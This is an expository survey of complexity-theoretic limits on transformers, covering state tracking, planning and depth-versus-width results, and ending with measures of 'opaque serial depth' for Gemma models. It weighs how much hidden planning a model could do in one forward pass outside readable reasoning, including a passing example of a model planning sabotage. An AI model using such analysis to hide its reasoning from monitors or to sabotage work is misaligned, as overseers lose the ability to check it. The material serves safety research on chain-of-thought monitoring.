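Four objects are not enough. At every level of the formula, the AND step needs rearrangements whose four-move combination doesn't cancel. With four objects, the possible combinations get simpler at each level, and at the third they always cancel. A group whose combinations always cancel after some number of levels is called solvable. Barrington's result holds for every finite group that is not solvable, the smallest of which has 60 elements.

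If TC0 is smaller than NC1, then no log-precision transformer can track five balls through every list of swaps, however long, in one forward pass. The result needs an unproven assumption for now, because no one has proved that any problem in P lies outside TC0.

### Tasks that only look serial

A list of updates can often be worked out in fewer steps than there are updates, even when each update applies to the result of the one before. For example, suppose a counter starts at 12 on a clock face, facing clockwise, and each "step" moves it one hour in the direction it faces. After "step, step, turn round, step, turn round, step", it is at 2.

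A parallel method can find the counter's position in two rounds of counting, even if the list has a million commands, instead of following it command by command. The first round counts, for every step at once, how many turns came before it. The step goes clockwise if that number is even and anticlockwise if it is odd. The second round adds up the steps, with clockwise as +1 and anticlockwise as −1. In the example, the first two steps and the last go clockwise and the third goes anticlockwise, so the total is 2 and the counter is at 2 o'clock.

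*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) gives the general result for machines that have a fixed set of states and change state with each symbol they read. A constant-depth shortcut computes the final state if the machine is solvable, in a sense that extends the one for groups. Otherwise, no such shortcut exists unless TC0 equals NC1. The clock-face puzzle is solvable in this sense and the five-cup puzzle is not, although both have an obvious step-by-step solution.

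Many everyday computations also have constant-depth methods. A circuit can sort a list by counting, for each item, how many others are smaller. Each count gives the item's place in the sorted order, and the circuit can do all the counts at the same time. Multiplication and division are in TC0 too, so a task that takes a person many minutes with a pencil may still be within the bound.

A model's failure at a state-tracking task is weak evidence that the task lies outside TC0, because training may not find a reliable shortcut even when one exists. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* reports that shallow transformers learned shortcuts for a wide variety of machines through ordinary training, but that these shortcuts worked poorly on sequences of unseen lengths. Merrill and colleagues compared three groups of 60 elements each, so that only a group's structure could make it harder than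 the others. One was addition on a 60-hour clock, one was more complicated but solvable, and one was not solvable. Transformers with a fixed number of layers failed to learn the unsolvable group, while a simple recurrent network with a single layer learned it. The transformers also did worse than recurrent networks on easier tasks.

### Planning with a map

In the simplest planning problem, the planner receives a list of every possible state of the world and every move between states, and must decide whether some sequence of moves leads from the start to the goal.

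If every move is reversible, deciding whether a route exists is connectivity in an undirected graph, which is complete for L. If some moves are one-way, it is complete for NL, the class of problems that a machine with logarithmic memory can solve if it may guess each step and accepts when at least one sequence of guesses succeeds. NL contains L and lies inside P. Finding a route is therefore beyond a single forward pass if TC0 is smaller than L or, for maps with one-way moves, if TC0 is smaller than NL.

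Both versions are still highly parallel. Twenty rounds of doubling are enough to find every route on a map with a million states, as in the earlier argument that L lies inside NC, and a transformer needs only slightly more than constant depth to solve connectivity. So the number of moves in a route is a poor guide to the depth needed to find it.

Chance makes planning harder. In a Markov decision process, the planner chooses an action in each state, and the action determines the probability of each possible next state. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that finding the best action for every state is complete for P. They also showed that the versions without chance can be solved quickly in parallel.

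A game on a circuit of AND and OR gates shows why planning under chance is more difficult. The game starts at the output gate and moves backwards towards the inputs. At an OR gate the planner chooses which way to go, and at an AND gate a coin toss decides. The planner wins on reaching an input bit that is 1. To guarantee a win, the planner needs only one good option at an OR gate but needs both to be good at an AND gate, because the coin could pick either. This is possible exactly when the circuit's output is 1. Evaluating a circuit is P-complete even without NOT gates, so planning under chance is at least as hard.

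Settling for a good plan instead of the best one doesn't always help. In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) construct decision problems from circuits of this kind and prove that any policy a fast parallel algorithm can compute does arbitrarily badly on some of them. Their proof assumes that some problems in P have no fast parallel solution.

### Planning from rules

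People making a plan usually know some facts about the situation and some rules about what each action does, but they rarely have a map of every possible state. In the standard formal version of this problem, the input lists n facts that can each be true or false. It also lists the available actions, with the conditions each one requires and the changes it makes. The task is to decide whether any sequence of actions reaches the goal.

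A short description can define an enormous map of states. Thirty true-or-false facts allow 2³⁰ states, which is more than a billion. A plan can also take more than a billion steps. In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The rules fit into a few lines, but with 30 discs the shortest solution takes 1,073,741,823 moves.

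Tom Bylander proved that this problem is complete for PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. The facts can represent the computer's memory and the actions can represent the steps of its program, so that a plan exists exactly when the program reaches its accepting state.

This is why Merrill and Sabharwal's claim about planning doesn't rely on a conjecture. The space hierarchy theorem shows that a computer with substantially more memory can solve more problems, so L is strictly smaller than PSPACE. The proof describes a machine with more memory that takes the program of any low-memory machine as input, simulates that machine running on its own program, and gives the opposite answer. It therefore disagrees with every low-memory machine on at least one input.

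The earlier argument about evaluating circuits applies here without a conjecture. If a uniform TC0 family could decide whether a plan exists, L would equal PSPACE, which is false. So no log-precision transformer can solve the general problem in one forward pass. The argument depends on uniformity, because nobody has ruled out that non-uniform TC0 contains all of PSPACE.

This result is certain, but it gives little support to the claim about hidden planning. Strobl and colleagues report a proof that a transformer allowed to write polynomially many tokens before it answers can solve exactly the problems in P. Nearly all theorists believe that PSPACE is larger than P, so written reasoning of that length would probably fail on this problem too. The safety argument depends on tasks that a model can do only by writing out its reasoning. Those tasks are in P, and every proof that a task in P lies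 outside TC0 still rests on a conjecture.

Requiring a reasonably short plan makes the problem easier but doesn't change this. If the number of actions is capped at a fixed power of n, the problem is complete for NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. Written reasoning of polynomial length could solve every instance only if P equals NP.

The table puts the tasks in order. A forward pass "fails" here if it gives a wrong answer on at least some inputs once they are long enough.

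| Task | Complete for | One forward pass fails if | Polynomially long written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking five objects through a list of swaps | NC1 | TC0 is smaller than NC1 | Enough |
| Finding a route on a full map with reversible moves | L | TC0 is smaller than L | Enough |
| Finding a route on a full map with one-way moves | NL | TC0 is smaller than NL | Enough |
| Finding the best policy when chance plays a part | P | TC0 is smaller than P | Enough |
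| Finding a short plan from rules | NP | TC0 is smaller than NP | Enough only if P = NP |
| Deciding whether any plan exists, from rules | PSPACE | No conjecture needed | Enough only if P = PSPACE |

### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

Liu and colleagues argue that many important problems, including reasoning, decision making and the simulation of physical systems, need more sequential steps, so parallel computation alone will not bring progress on them. They call this the Serial Scaling Hypothesis.

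Their definition of "inherently serial" is stricter than being outside TC0. A problem qualifies only if no circuits of polynomial size and polylogarithmic depth can solve it. Tracking five balls and finding routes on a map both count as parallel under this definition, even though a single forward pass probably cannot do either in general.

The evidence is better for some of Liu and colleagues' examples than for others. One of the better-supported examples is Rule 110, a row of cells that changes repeatedly, where each cell's next value depends on itself and its two neighbours. Theorists have proved that predicting such a row is P-complete. The case for mathematical questions is weaker. Liu and colleagues observe that grade-school word problems involve calculations that depend on one another, which resembles evaluating an arithmetic circuit, a P-complete problem. Someone could presumably write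 any such circuit as a very long word problem, but real school questions take only a few steps.

They also offer a rule of thumb that a problem is probably inherently serial if it looks like a long chain of steps, each depending on the previous ones. This rule seems to include too many problems. The clock-face puzzle and the five cups both fit the description, but the puzzle has a constant-depth solution and the cups need only logarithmic depth. A chain of dependent steps is a reason to look for a completeness proof, but it can't replace one.

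Some of their practical evidence does favour depth. In one experiment they cite from other researchers, a network with 8 layers of width 256 controlled a simulated humanoid better than one with 4 layers of width 4,096. They accept that measuring how serial real tasks are will take more empirical work.

### Lower bounds without a conjecture

Some limits on transformers don't depend on conjectures about complexity classes, but they concern transformers with a specific number of layers. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved the first such result for decoders (transformers with future masking) with more than one layer.

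Their task is to look up a chain of values in L tables, where each lookup needs the result of the previous one. With two tables, a prompt might list the mayor of every city in every year, then the city where each person lives, and then ask who was mayor in 1990 of the city where Ana lives. Formally, the model must compute

i₁ = f₁(w₁), i₂ = f₂(w₂, i₁), …, i_L = f_L(w_L, i_(L−1)),

where the prompt supplies the tables f and the query w.

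The table needed last comes first in the prompt. Because of masking, the positions that hold the list of mayors never receive information about Ana or 1990, so they cannot pick out the relevant entry in advance. Chen and colleagues model the transformer as players who each hold one part of the prompt and exchange short messages, with one round of messages per layer. They show that after L rounds, the player who has to answer still cannot distinguish between many versions of the table needed last.

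The theorem states that an L-layer decoder fails whenever

H · d · p ≤ n^(2^(−4L)),

where H is the number of attention heads, d is the size of each head's vectors, p is the number of bits per number, and n is the prompt length. It also requires L to be at most roughly log log n. With L + 1 layers, a decoder can do the same task at a much smaller width. A single layer is enough if the model may write down L intermediate results. This gives a proven advantage for written reasoning, with no conjecture about TC0.

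However, the theorem applies only to extremely long prompts. For a one-layer decoder with 8 heads, vectors of length 64 and 16-bit numbers, H · d · p = 8,192, so the prompt must have at least 8,192¹⁶ tokens, or about 4 × 10⁶². Each extra layer vastly increases the required length.

The theorem also does not place any task beyond transformers in general. For any fixed L, a small decoder with one more layer succeeds, so the task is in TC0. The proof also relies on masking. An unmasked transformer needs only on the order of log L layers, and Chen and colleagues show that proving a comparable lower bound for unmasked models would be a breakthrough on threshold circuits.

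### Worst cases and typical cases

A problem can count as hard in these results even if its typical instances are easy. Completeness concerns whether a method gets every instance right, so a transformer could fail on some instances and still be right on nearly all the inputs that anyone gives it. Overlooking this is the most common mistake in applying these results.

For example, Merrill and colleagues prove that tracking a chess game recorded by start and end squares is NC1-complete. Their proof uses fixed sequences of moves that shuffle a black rook and four black queens lined up on the back row. Nobody plays such games, so the proof gives no reason to expect a model to lose track of an ordinary one. Standard chess notation, which also names the piece that moves, may make tracking easier still.

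The same goes for planning. A model that wanted to sabotage a project would need a plan for only one situation, which might have an easy solution. Planning from rules is PSPACE-complete, but we can't infer from this how many dependent steps it takes to find such a plan. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their own hypothesis has the same limit, since a parallel method may cover most of the instances that occur in practice or give a good enough approximate answer. Merrill and Sabharwal add that theorists have shown that even approximate solutions are hard for some problems, but this has to be established for each problem separately.

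In *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers*, Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar (2026) trained four-layer transformers to predict the value at the top of a tree. The bottom of the tree holds 0s and 1s, and each higher node takes the majority value of the three below it. This task is in NC1, and proving that it lies outside TC0 would settle a major open question. The transformers got 79.7% of random trees right with 27 inputs and 68.4% with 729. A rule that uses only the total number of 1s scored 80.0% and 68.3%.

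The transformers had apparently learned to count the 1s in the input, which often gives the right answer on random inputs because a tree with more 1s at the bottom is more likely to have a 1 at the top. When training also rewarded correct values partway up the tree, accuracy became nearly perfect for trees with 27 and 81 inputs, so the earlier errors were not a sign of the theoretical limit.

There are exceptions, where hardness in the worst case carries over to typical cases, and tracking five objects is one of them. Take any list of rearrangements g₁, g₂, …, gₙ. Choose random rearrangements r₁, r₂, …, rₙ and replace the list with

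g₁r₁, r₁⁻¹g₂r₂, r₂⁻¹g₃r₃, …, rₙ₋₁⁻¹gₙrₙ.

Each new item is completely random, but when the items are combined in order, every r except the last cancels. Undoing rₙ then gives the answer to the original problem. A method that was right on 90% of random lists could therefore solve any list with high reliability, by randomizing it this way several times and taking the most common answer. So if no constant-depth circuit, even one that uses random numbers, can reliably track five objects on every list, none can be right on 90% of random lists either. This argument requires every item to be a random choice from all 120 rearrangements, so it doesn't cover a typical story in which a few people trade coins.

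## Applying an asymptotic bound to a model of fixed size

The TC0 bound concerns inputs that can grow without limit, but a deployed model has a maximum prompt length. Suppose a model accepts at most a million tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. The number of possible prompts is enormous but finite, so a circuit with three rows of gates could store the right answer to each one. The definition of TC0 constrains only how circuit size and depth grow with input length, so a circuit family can have any circuits for lengths up to a million and still belong to the class. Strictly speaking, the bound therefore does not rule out any task for any real model.

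In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal accept that their negative results don't settle what transformers can do on short inputs. For many tasks, every input length has a suitable transformer as well as a suitable circuit. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) shows how to construct, for a wide class of problems, a transformer that works on all inputs up to any chosen length N. The number of layers and heads stays bounded as N increases, while the width grows.

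The best reply is to ask how long an input a model can handle on a task, and what resources that takes, instead of whether it can do the task at all. For example, to combine a list of 64 rearrangements of five objects, a circuit could look up the result for the whole list in one round, or combine smaller groups and then combine their results. The table gives the size of the lookup table each method needs.

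| Items combined at a time | Rounds for 64 items | Entries in the lookup table |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 14,400 |
| 4 | 3 | 207 million |
| 8 | 2 | 4 × 10¹⁶ |
| 64 | 1 | 10¹³³ |

The shallow circuit in the objection is the one in the last row, which nobody could build. More efficient methods than lookup tables may exist, but if TC0 is smaller than NC1, no method can keep the number of rounds fixed as the list grows while using only polynomially many gates.

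### Doubling the length by adding a few layers

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, prove that transformers can recognize any regular language and solve graph connectivity by repeating a block of layers a number of times proportional to log n, where n is the input length. A regular language is a set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognize by reading one symbol at a time. One example is the set of swap lists that return all five balls to their starting cups.

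A model that repeats its layers a fixed number of times is an ordinary transformer in which some layers share weights, so the theorem also covers standard models. A transformer with d layers can solve these problems for inputs up to length 2^O(d), where the exponent grows in proportion to d.

The method works because two rearrangements can merge into one before anyone knows where the balls are. "Swap cups 1 and 3, then swap cups 3 and 5" always moves the ball in cup 1 to cup 5, the one in cup 5 to cup 3, and the one in cup 3 to cup 1. In the first round for a list of 64 rearrangements, position 2 merges its rearrangement with the one at position 1, position 4 merges its own with the one at position 3, and so on, leaving 32 results. In the second round, position 4 merges its result with the one at position 2, and so on, leaving 16 results that each cover four rearrangements. The next three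 rounds leave 8, 4 and 2 results. In the sixth round, position 64 merges the result for the second half of the list with the result for the first half.

Each round takes several layers. For each position, the model has to find the nearest earlier position still in use, fetch its result and look up the product. It must also clear the old values, since a layer can only add to a vector and not overwrite it, and then determine whether the position will be in use in the next round. If every round uses the same weights, the model does this last step by counting positions and dividing by two, and the division alone takes seven layers. A round then takes eight layers, and the model needs nine more at the end. If each layer has its own weights, as in most language models, the designer can build the round number into the weights. A round then takes four layers, with five more at the end. A sequence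 of 64 items takes six rounds, so it needs 4 × 6 + 5 = 29 layers, and each doubling of the length adds four.

For graph connectivity, the model uses the doubling method described earlier for finding routes on a map. It starts with a record of which pairs of points are one step apart. A route of at most two steps connects i to j if some midpoint k is within one step of both. Repeating this check doubles the maximum route length in the record each round, so six rounds are enough for routes of up to 64 steps.

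Each round takes two layers. The first checks every combination of i, k and j in parallel. The second averages the results for each pair (i, j) over all n midpoints k. The average is at least 1/n if any midpoint works and 0 if none does, so the model can tell the two cases apart. Setting up the computation and reading out the answer take 18 more layers in total.

The table applies these formulas to models with 32 and 80 layers, the depths Merrill and Sabharwal use as examples for smaller and larger language models.

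| Layers | Rearrangements, if all rounds share weights | Rearrangements, if each layer has its own weights | Points on a map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 4 | 64 | 128 |
| 80 | 256 | 262,144 | 2.1 billion |

For layers with their own weights, Merrill and Sabharwal give slightly higher figures, 107 and 440,000, but those assume a fractional number of rounds.

The last column is misleading because context length would limit the size of the map long before the number of layers did. For a map with n points, the construction needs n² tokens to describe the map and n³ filler tokens for the computation. A map with 128 points takes about 2.1 million tokens, and a context of a million tokens has room for only 99 points. Some of the attention heads also need to attend to later positions, which language models do not allow. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) gives an earlier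 construction for connectivity that also uses logarithmic depth, with a width that grows as a small power of the input length.

The table gives a lower bound on how far a model with suitable weights can get, and a better construction could raise it. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) states that tracking five objects needs a number of layers at least proportional to log n unless TC0 equals NC1. The conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ implies by itself only that the number of layers must grow without limit. For circuits, the growth can be slightly slower than log n, because the lookup table for merging about log n items at a time is still polynomial in size.

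### The costs of depth, width and written steps

Once a model is deep enough, adding a fixed number of layers doubles the input length it can handle. Adding width is much less efficient. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer with a fixed number of layers remains in TC0 even if its width, or its number of filler tokens, grows as any fixed power of the input length n. Assuming again that TC0 is smaller than NC1, such a model could track five objects through ever longer lists only if its width grew faster than any fixed power of n.

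Logarithmically many written steps don't help either. If the chain of thought has at most c log₂ n tokens from a vocabulary of size V, the number of possible texts is at most about V^(c log₂ n) = n^(c log₂ V), which is polynomial in n. A circuit can check them all in parallel and keep the one in which every token is what the model would have written at that point. Merrill and Sabharwal conclude that transformers with this many written steps are still in TC0, so for these tasks the number of written steps has to grow faster than the number of layers would.

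This comparison favours depth, but the formulas leave out a practical advantage of text. Developers fix the number of layers before training, while a deployed model can write more tokens for a longer problem, up to its context limit.

Some theorems that seem to show width can replace depth assume that a feed-forward network can compute any function of a vector. Yehudai, Sanford and colleagues (2025) make this assumption in *Depth-Width Tradeoffs for Transformers on Graph Tasks*. They describe a two-layer transformer that can tell a single ring of n points from two rings of n/2 points, with vectors whose length is proportional to n. A similar method solves connectivity on any graph with high probability if the vectors are slightly longer. Both methods use attention to pack a description of the graph into one vector, and the feed-forward network then solves the problem. Under the assumption,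 this last step can contain a long serial computation. Real feed-forward networks have only a few steps, so we learn more from the result about how attention moves information than about serial work.

The result is still relevant to small problems, because a language model's vectors are much longer than the number of points in a small graph. In experiments with a fixed number of parameters, Yehudai and colleagues found tasks where shallow, wide models were as accurate as deep, narrow ones and much faster. They also prove that width is sometimes necessary. If each token lists one point's outgoing connections, then finding two points that connect to each other in both directions requires

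m · p · H · L ≥ c · n for some constant c,

where m is the length of the vectors, p the number of bits per number, H the number of heads per layer and L the number of layers. Doubling the number of points therefore requires doubling this product, so a few more layers are not enough.

A second layer can also greatly reduce the width a model needs. *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms* (2024) proves that a single layer needs a total width roughly proportional to the size of the input to solve connectivity. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) studies models that write out their search of a map one point at a time, turning back at dead ends. On a map with N points, choosing the next point with a single layer can require heads × width × precision to grow as N², but with two layers it only has to grow as N log N.

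Additional layers let the model look ahead before it writes the next point on its route. With k layers, where k is at least 3, the construction looks ahead 1 + 2^(k−3) steps, which is 129 steps for ten layers and 257 for eleven. So even a model that writes down its route could check a long stretch of the map before each move without writing out that check.

### What trained models learn

These constructions show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. To test this, Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers to track five objects, using only the 60 rearrangements that an even number of swaps can produce. In one series of models, they fixed the width at 512 and used between 6 and 24 layers. In the other, they fixed the number of layers at 6 and varied the width from 128 to 1,024. Training on long lists from the start didn't work, so they began with lists of two items and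 repeatedly doubled the length. For each size, they took the best of several runs and recorded the last position at which the model was at least 95% accurate. If n is that position, d the number of layers and w the width, the results fit these lines:

d = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8 (r² = 0.93)

n = 7.2 log₂ w − 41.7 (r² = 0.98)

On the first line, doubling the length takes about five more layers, close to the four in the construction. On the same line, trained models with 24 layers can handle about 310 items, while the construction with 24 layers handles only 16. If the line continued, 32 layers would be enough for about 1,000 items and 80 layers for about a million, but nobody has tested this, and the models did only this one task.

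Width helped far less, with each doubling adding only about seven items. If that trend continued, a six-layer model would need vectors of about 2⁴⁹ numbers to match one with 24 layers. This extrapolates from only four widths, but the difference is so large that the exact number hardly matters.

*The Lagrangian Brain* (2026), a less reliable source, reports a result that fits this pattern. Transformers with two or six layers and a width of 128 got at most 14.4% of lists of 40 rearrangements completely right, even though that length was within the training range. The line for width predicts that a six-layer model this narrow will handle only about nine rearrangements.

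Transformers also seem to learn different lengths separately. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) reports that they learned state tracking fairly efficiently when every list had the same length but needed much more data when lengths varied. Recurrent networks reused one solution across lengths, while transformers tended to learn a new one for each. This resembles the separate circuit for each length that the objection describes, and it means success at length 50 is weak evidence about length 60.

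In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) found a more precise relation between depth and the path lengths a transformer can handle. They studied a simplified transformer in which each layer stores its output beside the earlier values instead of adding it to them. With L layers, this model can determine connectivity in graphs where the shortest path between any two connected nodes is at most 3^L steps.

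Each layer can triple a point's reach, rather than double it, because attention can extend a path in both of its stages. Suppose each point has information about everything within r steps. Two points up to 2r steps apart have overlapping neighbourhoods, so attention can match them. The first point then receives information about everything within r steps of the second, which extends its reach to 3r. Two layers reach 9 steps, three reach 27 and ten reach 59,049. Ye and colleagues prove that this limit is exact without relying on a conjecture, but only for their simplified model with non-negative weights.

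The experimental results matched this limit even though training allowed negative weights. Simplified two-layer models were at least 99% accurate for pairs of points up to 9 steps apart, and simplified three-layer models for pairs up to 27 steps apart. Both were unreliable beyond those distances. A standard two-layer transformer also had a limit of 9 steps.

Having enough layers did not guarantee that a model learned a general method. Ye and colleagues trained standard two-layer transformers on random graphs with 20 points, where each pair had an 8% chance of a direct connection. The models got almost every new graph of this type completely right. They got almost none right when the graph consisted of two separate chains of ten points, or two separate groups of ten with every pair of points in a group directly connected. The longest path in a chain of ten points has nine steps, so two layers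 were enough for these graphs. Adding layers didn't solve the problem.

The models had learned to guess that two points were connected if both had many neighbours. Training rewarded this shortcut because some random graphs had paths longer than nine steps, which a two-layer model could not follow. When Ye and colleagues removed those graphs from the training data, the same architecture learned the real method and succeeded on the two chains. The original failure would have looked like a limit of the architecture to anyone who tested only the first models.

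*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov et al., 2024) also found that the choice of training data was crucial. Its six-layer models read a map with one-way connections and had to name the next point on a route to a goal. In random maps the goal is usually only one or two steps away, and models trained on these were inaccurate even at five steps. When the training data contained all distances equally often, a model learned to search up to 20 steps ahead on maps of up to 41 points. A model trained on at most 12 steps could also search 13 and 14 steps ahead, but no further.

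Saparov and colleagues then examined which attention operations affected the answers and concluded that the successful models had learned to merge known paths into longer ones, which can double the path length with each layer. This method was much harder to learn on larger maps. With eight layers and up to 236 million training examples, the share of successful runs fell close to zero as the maps grew. On maps of 31 points, larger models did not reliably need less training. All of these models were tiny, and Saparov and colleagues allow that much larger ones might behave differently.

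Scale sometimes helps when a model has to learn a graph's connections during training instead of reading them in the prompt. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (Roy, 2025) found that larger models inferred connections better on grids, but models struggled with graphs made up of many separate parts.

### Which tasks are affected at realistic lengths

Whether the limit matters in practice depends largely on how much information it takes to describe the combined effect of several steps. Any number of swaps among five cups produces one of 120 rearrangements, which takes 7 bits to record. On a map with n points, n² bits are enough to record which points connect within a given number of steps. In both cases a model can merge steps in pairs, so the number of steps it can cover grows exponentially with the number of layers.

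For tasks like these, the TC0 bound is a weak constraint on a model with several dozen layers. It has enough layers to track at least 64 updates, and probably many more. Its context or width will limit the size of a map before its depth does. The bound would matter for a very long record of changes, such as a program log with millions of entries. It doesn't apply at any length to tasks with constant-depth methods, like the clock-face puzzle or sorting. When a trained model fails on short versions of any of these tasks, the cause is more likely to be its training than the bound.

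Merging is much less useful when there are many possible states. If thirty true-or-false facts describe a situation, a step could have a different effect in each of 2³⁰ states, and a full record of where every state leads would take about 32 billion bits. The model could not fit this into its vectors. Unless the task has special structure, the model has to start from the actual situation and work forward one step at a time. If each step takes at least one layer, a model with 80 layers can do at most 80 steps in one pass, and adding a layer allows at most one more step instead of multiplying the number of steps.

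Simulating an arbitrary polynomial-time program and finding the best policy under chance are P-complete problems in general. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that for such problems, even a number of layers that grows as a power of log n, where n is the input length, is not enough unless NC equals P. The conjecture that NC and P differ is also about growth, so we can't use it to work out the length at which a particular model fails. A model may handle a few steps at once from memory, and a plan with twenty dependent steps might fit within its layers without combining any steps. But these are the tasks for which a limit of a few dozen serial steps would matter at the lengths people care about.

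## Counting the serial steps between readable tokens

A layer contains many operations in sequence, so the number of layers alone doesn't determine how many serial steps a model takes between one token and the next. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure opaque serial depth in a much smaller unit, a single arithmetic operation on one or two numbers. Their result quantifies the premise that one forward pass has room for only a few dependent steps.

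### The definition

The circuits in this definition carry numbers on their wires instead of bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow two kinds of gate:

- Associative operations on two numbers, such as addition, multiplication, maximum and minimum.
- Functions of one number that consist of smooth pieces. Examples are the exponential function and ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

Each gate counts as one step. A chip needs several levels of AND, OR and NOT gates to add two numbers, but if all numbers have the same fixed bit length, these levels only multiply the count by a constant, which the definition leaves out.

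Each gate takes at most two inputs, so large sums need a tree of additions, and a model's depth grows slowly with prompt length. This is compatible with the TC0 theorem, whose threshold gates take any number of inputs and can add n numbers in constant depth.

If a network has S parameters and computes the function f, its depth is

Depth(f) = min over circuits C that compute f (length of the longest path in C),

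where the size of C must be polynomial in S, to exclude giant lookup tables. "Polynomial" again describes growth, though, while a particular model has only one size. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that anyone who bases a decision on the measure might consider only circuits that experts judge to be reasonable.

To get from depth to opaque depth, they treat a model's whole run as one large circuit. A run that writes 500 tokens becomes 500 copies of the network, with each copy's output wired to the inputs of all later copies. Whoever does the calculation then marks some nodes as interpretable, including the prompt and the final answer. Each marked node is a function of the marked nodes that come just before it, and the opaque serial depth is the greatest depth among these functions.

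If every token is marked, no unmarked path can run through more than one copy, so the result is the depth of a single forward pass. The last pass is the deepest because it reads the longest text. If the chain-of-thought tokens are not marked, a path can run through all the copies, and the depth can be about 500 times as large.

### The algorithm on a small network

Finding the shallowest circuit for a large network is likely intractable. But any circuit that computes the same function gives an upper bound on the minimum depth, and the network's own code describes one. The algorithm starts at a marked node and searches the operations connected to it. At each operation, it adds that operation's depth to the depth of the longest branch beyond it, and it stops when it reaches another marked node. An operation that adds n numbers has a depth of log₂ n, rounded up.

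Brown-Cohen and colleagues demonstrate this on a network that takes in one number, passes it through two hidden layers with four neurons each, and puts out one number:

1. Each neuron in the first layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies ReLU, which takes 2 steps. The four neurons work in parallel, so they add nothing further.
2. Each neuron in the second layer multiplies four numbers by weights (1 step), adds the results in a tree (2 steps) and applies ReLU (1 step), which makes 4.
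3. The output multiplies four numbers by weights (1 step) and adds them (2 steps), which makes 3.

The depth is at most 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. With 1,024 neurons in each hidden layer instead of four, each sum would take 10 steps instead of 2, and the total would be 25. Making the network 256 times as wide adds 16 steps, while a third hidden layer of four neurons would add 4.

### Results for the Gemma models

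Gemma is Google's family of models with public weights. The table gives the depth of the Gemma 3 models at their maximum context length, with input and output tokens marked as readable. The number in each name gives the approximate parameter count in billions.

| Model | Layers | Count by hand | Automatic calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 | 7,958 |
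| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 | 14,856 |

Counted by hand, each layer has between 173 and 188 serial steps. The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the serial depth, and most of the increase in depth comes from its extra layers.

The calculator in the last column is a program that Brown-Cohen and colleagues released with their paper. It reads a network's code and looks up the depth of each operation. It takes seconds, while a count by hand can take hours, and it needs only an architecture, not a trained model. It overestimates depth by about 28% relative to the counts by hand because it follows the code literally. Suppose a neuron multiplies six inputs by weights, adds the results and then adds a constant. The program counts 4 steps for the weighted sum and 1 for the constant. A person can treat the constant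 as a seventh term in the sum, which still takes only 4 steps.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also used the calculator on a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many feed-forward networks and each token passes through only a few of them. The model had 91 billion parameters, about 11 billion of them active for any one token, and the calculator gave a depth of 4,096. They compared this with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B and concluded that mixture-of-experts models are likely to be shallower than dense ones, which use all their parameters for every token.

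This comparison is unfair because the mixture-of-experts model had 28 layers and the calculation assumed 512 tokens of text, while Gemma 3 12B has 48 layers and its calculation assumed about 128,000. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) gives calculator results for two newer Gemma 4 models at the same text length. There the mixture-of-experts model has the greater depth, 21,235 with 26 billion parameters, compared with 13,750 for the dense model with 31 billion. The claim that experts reduce depth should probably be dropped.

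### Redwood Research's version

In September 2026, Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, published its own version of the measure in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues). This version keeps the overall definition but changes the rules for circuits. A gate may compute any function that turns two 32-bit values into one 32-bit value, and a circuit may have at most 10²⁶ gates. The fixed limit avoids the problem with "polynomial", and its exact value hardly matters because complexity theorists doubt that moderately larger circuits can save much depth.

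For a standard transformer with L layers, vectors of length d and a text of S tokens, they give the approximation

depth ≈ L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

where the brackets mean rounding up. The logarithms come from the large sums in each layer. Four of these are sums over the numbers in a vector, and one is a sum over the positions in the text.

In a model with 80 layers, vectors of length 8,192 and a context of about a million tokens (2²⁰), each layer contributes 4 · 13 + 20 + 17 = 89 steps, for a total of 7,120. Doubling the length of the vectors would add 320 steps, doubling the context would add 80, and doubling the number of layers would add 7,120. Depth in this sense depends mostly on the number of layers, but it can also be measured for architectures where it is unclear what a layer is.

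### Why one model has two depths

Redwood Research puts Gemma 3 1B at 1,954, less than half of the 4,490 that Brown-Cohen and colleagues found. Three techniques make the difference:

- Packing. Gemma's internal numbers have 16 bits, so two fit into one 32-bit value. The first round of a sum can then combine four numbers per gate instead of two.
- Fusing. Multiplying two numbers by fixed weights, adding the results and applying ReLU takes three steps in the original definition. It is a single function of two values, so under the new rules one gate can do it.
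- Working in parallel. Normalization divides a vector by a measure of its size. A circuit can compute that measure while it does the next matrix multiplication on the unnormalized vector, and divide afterwards.

The table compares the two counts for one of the model's 22 layers whose attention covers only the latest 512 tokens.

| Operation | Brown-Cohen and colleagues | Redwood Research |
|---|---|---|
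| Normalize the incoming vector | 17 | 0 (in parallel) |
| Compute queries, keys and values | 12 | 10 |
| Normalize and scale them, and encode positions | 17 | 0 (in parallel or merged into other steps) |
| Score pairs of positions | 9 | 9 |
| Turn scores into weights and average the values | 21 | 13 |
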